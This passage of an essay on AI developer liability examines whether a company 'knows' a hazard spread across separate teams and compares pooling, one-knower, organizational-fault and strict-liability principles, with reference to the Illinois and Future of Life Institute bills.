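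The error rate combines the chances that the search misses the right document, that a language model misstates its contents, and that the final check fails. A company knows a fact if the best available score reaches a threshold. The reference cost and the threshold both depend on the context, and the threshold can reflect the legal standard or the stakes.

Suppose the reference search time is one hour, and the three kinds of error have independent probabilities of 5%, 10% and 2%. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%. If the AI developer could find the hazard with a six-minute search, the score is 0.84 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.76. If the search would take four hours, the score falls to 0.84 ÷ 5, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.7, the developer knows of the hazard in the first case but not in the second.

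This does show that storing information need not amount to knowing it. But the formula measures how much work it takes to answer a question someone has already thought of. If the AI developer's staff had asked whether the filter would catch dangerous uses of the new tool, they might have needed only six minutes to find out, but nobody asked. Perrier suggests that avoiding an easy search could count as wilful blindness, but that would not cover a search that never occurred to anyone.

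The protection would also shrink as search improves. With a fast and accurate AI system, a company could look up almost anything in its files for a few cents, and on Perrier's account it would then know almost everything in them. Similarly, people with smartphones can find the capital of any country in seconds and would trust the answer, but most of us would not say that they know every capital. Clark and Chalmers's last condition avoids this result, because people have not previously accepted most of what they could look up. But for a company, the condition would also rule out knowledge of the flag that nobody read and the finding in the research agent's notes.

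A better reply is to consider what the company uses each record for. If it runs software to detect a certain kind of danger and has arranged for the results to affect what it does, it is reasonable to say the company knows those results. It is much less reasonable to say it knows every sentence in its stored chats. In the Raine case, this would distinguish the flags from the rest of Adam's messages, because his parents describe the moderation software as designed to identify users at risk. But if the flags led to no action and no program was looking for a pattern among them, this reply would not support a finding that OpenAI knew Adam was in danger.

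## How dispersed knowledge should affect a developer's blame

The AI developer may deserve blame for the hazard even if it did not know about it. People often blame someone for failing to find out about a danger, and they make allowances for someone who tried to find out and was unlucky. Courts, regulators and the public could judge the company by any of four principles:

- **Pooling:** blame the company as if it knew everything that its employees' facts imply together.
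- **One knower:** blame it only if at least one person knew of the hazard.
- **Organizational fault:** blame it for the earlier choices that kept the facts apart.
- **Strict liability:** make it pay for the harm, whatever anybody knew.

### The case for each principle

Pooling is attractive because companies can find things out more easily than people can. In *Institutional knowledge and its normative implications*, the philosopher Säde Hormio argues that large institutions have fewer excuses for ignorance than individuals do, because they can assign experts to a question, pay for research, or hire people with skills they lack. Someone who fails to connect three facts may just have been busy, but a company with thousands of employees could have assigned one of them to connect the facts.

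This is a good reason to think the company should have known, but it does not show that the company did know. Hormio does not count information as an institution's knowledge if it is too fragmented. In one example, five engineers at a large phone-repair company know that one of them is installing malware on customers' phones, but they tell nobody else there. Hormio concludes that the company does not know, since it could not have warned its customers. Pooling also means blaming a company however hard it tried to bring the facts together.

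The one-knower principle is arguably fair, because a person who knew of the hazard could have tried to stop the release, so the company had a real chance to act differently. It also lets companies predict what will make them guilty. But it treats a developer whose warning email got lost the same as one whose managers never cared whether the teams talked to each other.

Organizational fault avoids this result by basing blame on earlier conduct. A driver who falls asleep makes no choice at the moment of the crash, but we can blame him for setting out exhausted. Similarly, the developer's managers may have decided months before the release that nobody needed to compare the teams' findings. But that decision may have been reasonable at the time, even if it looks careless in hindsight.

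Strict liability makes it unnecessary to investigate who knew what. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for the resulting injuries, even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and can seriously endanger others however careful people are.

The comparison with dynamite fits the three-team example poorly. A half-hour meeting of all three teams would probably have revealed the hazard, so ordinary care could have removed it. Weil's argument is more persuasive for dangers that a careful developer would miss. Strict liability makes careful and careless developers pay the same amount for the same harm, so we cannot use it to decide which of them deserves condemnation.

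### Five versions of the release

The principles are easier to compare if we vary why nobody at the AI developer acted on the three facts. In each version below, the tool ships on Monday and people are hurt.

- **No channel:** none of the company's procedures would have brought the three facts together, and nobody had considered whether they should.
- **One failure:** a reviewer compares all three teams' notes before every release. This has worked well for years, but the mail server loses a correction that the safeguards team sent on Friday.
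- **Security:** the company forbade the teams to discuss their projects with each other, in order to protect its secrets, and gave nobody access to all three.
- **Ignored report:** a reviewer works out the hazard and sends a report to the release manager, who files it and does nothing.
- **No peer:** the company has a review as good as any in the industry, but no comparable developer checks for this kind of interaction, so none would have noticed the hazard.

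| Version | Pooling | One knower | Organizational fault | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | To blame | Not to blame | To blame if a reasonable developer would have had a channel | Must pay |
| One failure | To blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Must pay |
| Security | To blame | Not to blame | To blame for giving nobody full access, but not for separating the teams | Must pay |
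| Ignored report | To blame | To blame, because the reviewer knew | To blame if the company let managers ignore such reports | Must pay |
| No peer | To blame | Not to blame | Probably not to blame, unless the check was cheap and the danger serious | Must pay |

Pooling and strict liability each give the same verdict in all five versions. This is a serious objection to pooling, because a principle of blame should treat a company that lost one email differently from a company that had no review at all. The objection doesn't apply to strict liability, which is meant to decide who pays. Diamantis's functional test draws finer distinctions between the versions and would probably excuse the company in the no-peer version.

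Pooling and strict liability lead to different results in other situations. If a regulator discovers the hazard on Monday morning, before anyone is hurt, there is no harm for the company to pay for, but pooling could still justify a penalty. If nobody had ever tested the model with the tool, pooling would excuse the company, but strict liability would still make it pay for any injuries.

If no competitor made the check that a developer omitted, the case is difficult for anyone who judges companies by what their competitors do. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug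 owners did not supply radios either, but a radio cost very little compared with a barge and its cargo. An AI developer could likewise be at fault for omitting a cheap check that none of its competitors made.

Under the one-knower principle, the company is to blame only in the version where it ignored the report. It is right to blame the company there, because ignoring a warning from someone employed to give it is worse than never receiving one. But under the same principle, the company would have escaped blame if it had never employed the reviewer.

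### What each principle rewards

Pooling employees' knowledge removes the one-knower principle's incentive to scatter facts, but it gives companies a reason not to collect the facts at all. Suppose a rival developer ships a similar tool without testing what its model can do with it. The rival's employees know the shipping date and the gap in the filter, but these two facts don't establish a hazard. Under pooling, the developer that ran the test would therefore be to blame, while the rival that skipped it would not. Pooling could also penalize a company for keeping records that a less careful company would have deleted.

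Diamantis worries instead about overspending on compliance, and in 1992 a federal judge in Pennsylvania warned that treating a company as if it knew everything its employees know "would likely paralyze" it. A company might overspend on processing facts it cannot avoid having, such as customers' complaints, and at the same time underspend on tests it could choose not to run.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) uses economics to study a similar problem in corporate crime. It examines what happens when companies are liable for their employees' crimes no matter how well they policed their staff. Monitoring prevents some crimes, but it also makes the government more likely to learn about the rest. A company that monitors its employees may therefore pay more in fines than one that doesn't.

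Suppose, for example, that the fine for a violation is $100 million and the government detects 10% of violations at companies that do not monitor their staff. These companies pay an average of $10 million per violation. Suppose also that monitoring prevents half of all violations but raises the chance of detecting the rest to 60%. A company that monitors then pays an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $30 million, for each violation that would have happened without monitoring. Monitoring will reduce what a company pays only if the law cuts the fine for companies that monitor by more than two thirds.

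Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, recommends that the law keep companies liable for their employees' crimes but substantially reduce the penalty for those that monitor their staff, report violations and cooperate with investigators. Federal sentencing guidelines already offer such reductions, but Arlen argues that they are too small. The percentage reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, where they matter most. Crimes at publicly traded companies lasted just as long after the guidelines took effect as before. This is weak evidence for Arlen's argument, since many other things affect how long a crime lasts.

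Since 1999, federal prosecutors have often declined to charge companies that police themselves well. Arlen considers this a stronger incentive than the guidelines.

Arlen wrote about employees who break the law, whereas the AI developer's three teams did nothing wrong. But in both cases, a company decides whether to pay for information that others could use against it. The same reasoning suggests that a developer that discovers and reports a hazard should receive a much smaller penalty than one that waits for a regulator to find it. The smaller penalty matters most for incidents that only the developer is likely to discover, such as the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found by searching its old records.

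Developers have less reason to avoid monitoring for disasters. If a model helps someone kill a hundred people, the public will learn of the deaths whether or not the developer was monitoring the model, although investigators may need the developer's records to trace the deaths to the model. Monitoring therefore does more to prevent the disaster than to expose the company. Strict liability would encourage developers to look for such dangers, because they would have to pay for the harm even if they had not looked.

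Very large penalties can backfire, however. Hamdani and Klement argue that professional firms might do less internal monitoring if a penalty could destroy them, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Their argument may not apply fully to AI developers, which have outside shareholders and are structured differently.

### Two opposite proposals

American proposals for AI developers' liability range from strict liability to broad immunity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause any of the following:

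- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly. If the three-team hazard caused a disaster on this scale, the developer would have to pay in all five versions. In a second model bill, on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) reasons that developers are best placed to prevent harm because they have almost exclusive access to the design choices and evaluation results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. This reasoning applies well to scattered knowledge, since an injured person usually cannot find out which team knew what.

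Most accidents would fall below the bill's thresholds, and courts would still decide those cases under existing law, where fault and knowledge often matter. For the largest disasters, liability deters too little because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $500 million, so the threat of liability gives it a tenth of the incentive the danger justifies.

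Insurance could help compensate victims, but insurers find some AI risks hard to model. Developers also have no reason to insure against these harms unless they expect to be liable for them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers instead. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage, if they involve weapons of mass destruction or if a model, acting without meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had published and followed a safety protocol, published a report on the model, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill,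 according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

For the one-failure version, supporters can reasonably argue that a developer that openly describes its precautions and follows them should not be ruined by an accident it did not foresee. But the bill would also protect many developers that had no way of combining what their teams knew. The protocol has to summarize how the developer tests for risks, reduces them and decides when a model needs further assessment, but the bill does not require anyone to compare different teams' findings. Recklessness normally requires awareness of a risk, so a developer could keep its immunity because no one had put the facts together.

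The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page for it, *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in January 2027 and also creates confidential channels for employees' concerns. Audits could weaken a company's incentive not to look for hazards, because an outside auditor can ask who compares the teams' findings even if the company would rather not ask.

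At least one frontier developer has accepted the principle of liability for severe harms, in a blueprint for AI regulation that rejected any "blanket safe harbor" from it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy organization that reviewed the blueprint, thought this liability would give the other obligations consequences, but noted that the developer had stated a single principle and left policymakers to turn it into a workable standard. Such a standard would have to specify whether liability depends on what the developer knew.

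### Whether a company can deserve blame

Pooling, the one-knower principle and organizational fault all assume that a company can deserve blame. Philip Pettit defended this assumption in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice between better and worse options.
- It has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge them.
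- It has enough control to act on its judgment.

Pettit thinks a company can meet these conditions through its procedures for making decisions. He begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case, in which the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. If only individuals could be responsible, he argues, a group could do great harm with nobody to answer for it, and people would have a reason to organize themselves to get that result. He therefore argues for holding the company itself responsible.

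The AI developer's employees had all the evidence between them, but the company was in a position to judge the release only if it had some way of bringing that evidence together. Pettit's conditions are easier to apply to the company's earlier decision about how to review releases, so that decision is a better basis for finding the organization at fault than its employees' pooled knowledge. The lack of anyone else to blame is also a weak reason for blaming the company, because some accidents, possibly including the lost email, are nobody's fault.

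Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School denies that companies can deserve blame. She thinks a company may be a moral agent, but that blame is appropriate only for beings that can feel guilt, and companies have no feelings. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argued that we can still punish a company merely to deter wrongdoing, whereas a person must be guilty first. She would direct blame at senior managers, and suggested that impairing the company, for example by barring it from public contracts, could indirectly punish those managers.

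Other philosophers think a company's lack of feelings rules out only some kinds of blame. David Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes the paradox that companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities that would make angry blame appropriate. He resolves it by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility, and that a company can have one kind without another.

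In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Stephanie Collins replies more directly that organizations can feel guilt. She regards members as physical parts of an organization, much as an engine is part of a motorcycle. A motorcycle gets its colour from its parts, and on her account an organization gets feelings from members who have them as part of their roles, so if the release manager feels guilty about the accident in that role, the company does too.

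This analogy is open to doubt, because a whole does not share every property of its parts. A motorcycle with a red fuel tank and black wheels is partly red, but it is less clear that a company feels partly guilty if one manager is distraught and thousands of employees feel nothing. The analogy also would not explain pooled knowledge, because even if the company inherits what each team knows, as it might inherit a manager's guilt, no employee knows of the hazard.

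Collins's argument that an organization can be blameworthy for its attitudes and character, as well as its choices, is more useful here. The developer with no channel may never have decided against having one, so it is hard to identify a bad choice. But we could reasonably call the developer indifferent to danger if it repeatedly released products without asking how they might interact, though not if it only lost one email.

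Even if Sepinwall is right, the difference between these developers still matters. A legislature could set penalties by how badly each company had organized its reviews and defend them entirely as deterrence. On her view, though, it could not defend presenting the penalty as moral condemnation of the company itself.

### What happens to the individuals

Blaming the company could let executives avoid responsibility for decisions they made. The company could pay a fine while the people who decided that releases did not need a joint review keep their jobs and bonuses. Sepinwall's proposal to blame senior managers addresses this, but they should be blamed only for what they personally decided or neglected. In the three-team example, no executive knew of the hazard, and an executive who had set up a sound review would have done nothing wrong.

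Ordinary employees often have a good excuse whether or not anyone blames the company. Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* examines how an organization's practices affect what people know about the consequences of their actions. If the developer's secrecy rules kept the product plans from the safeguards team, the team's engineers have an excuse because they did not know, and could not reasonably have found out, that the gap in the filter was about to become dangerous.

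Penalties also burden people who had no part in the decision. Diamantis notes that an unjust conviction harms shareholders, employees and creditors. Collins would divide the costs of an organization's wrongdoing according to how deeply each member was implicated. A fine cannot do this, because it reduces the value of every share equally. The company could come closer to this by recovering bonuses from the executives responsible for the review process.

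In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins sets a strict standard for individuals. Members are excused for their part in an organization's wrong only if they use their role to signal that they disavow it. This standard works well for the ignored report, where the reviewer objected in the most obvious way available and the release manager did not. It is too demanding for the three teams, who could not disavow a danger they had not noticed.

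### How far the duty to combine information extends

Hormio thinks institutions are responsible for making sure information about important issues is not too fragmented. But not everyone needs to know everything. A university can let one biologist be the only person who knows about an obscure frog, as long as the relevant managers know whom to ask. Hormio also distinguishes *operating knowledge*, which lets an organization do something, from *shared knowledge*, which its members can pool and think about. Hormio's example is a mission in which one spy knows the target, another the method, and a third the time and place. Together they can carry it out, although none knows the whole plan.

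Similarly, an AI developer can release a complicated product that no single employee fully understands. But the spies' separate instructions were designed to fit together, whereas nobody intended the three teams' work to produce a hazard. An organization that relies on operating knowledge to ship its products therefore needs some shared knowledge of how they could go wrong.

The scale of the possible harm strengthens this duty. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a joint review costs $200,000 per release, 1% of releases have a hazard that will cause harm if nobody notices it, and the review catches half of these hazards. The review then prevents harm in one release out of 200, so Hand's test requires it if the average harm is more than $40 million.

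| Harm from one missed hazard | Average harm prevented per release | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | No |
| $40 million | $200,000 | Break-even |
| $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |

A developer that might cause $1 billion of harm should therefore hold a review that would be wasteful for a company whose mistakes cost $10 million. But this reasoning has no obvious limit. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, a check that prevented one disaster in a million releases would be worth up to $1 million per release. Someone could invent thousands of such checks, and nobody could confidently estimate how likely each one was to prevent a disaster. Employees who had to do them all would have less time for the likeliest dangers.

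A narrower duty would require a review when there is a specific reason for one, such as a developer giving a model a new tool. Someone would then compare what the model can do with the tool against what the safeguards cover. This review would have caught the three-team hazard without requiring every employee to report everything to everyone.

Higher stakes also do not mean that a developer knew about a hazard. A surgeon has a stronger duty than a barber to check for allergies, but a surgeon who forgets to check does not know that the patient has one just because the duty was stronger. The possibility of a catastrophe can make failing to conduct a review grossly negligent, and it can justify a severe penalty for that negligence.

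Security is a good reason to limit how many people see the combined facts. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 0.3% with three reviewers and about 26% with 300. The combined report is also more dangerous than any separate note, because an attacker could learn from it which tool to use and that the filter will not interfere.

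These risks are a reason to use a few trusted reviewers rather than many, but they seldom justify having none. Hormio gives private information about people as an example of information that should sometimes stay fragmented, but the three teams' facts don't include any.

Security staff could object that a reviewer with access to every project is an especially valuable target for spies. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the reviewer learns. The evaluation team would have to disclose that the model can carry out the dangerous task with a certain tool, but not how it does so. The product team would have to give the shipping date, but not the tool's code. If even this were too risky to share with one trusted person, the developer could keep the tool switched off until somebody could compare the two teams' information. The developer might lose customers or help a less careful competitor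 by delaying, so it has a reason to arrange the review early.
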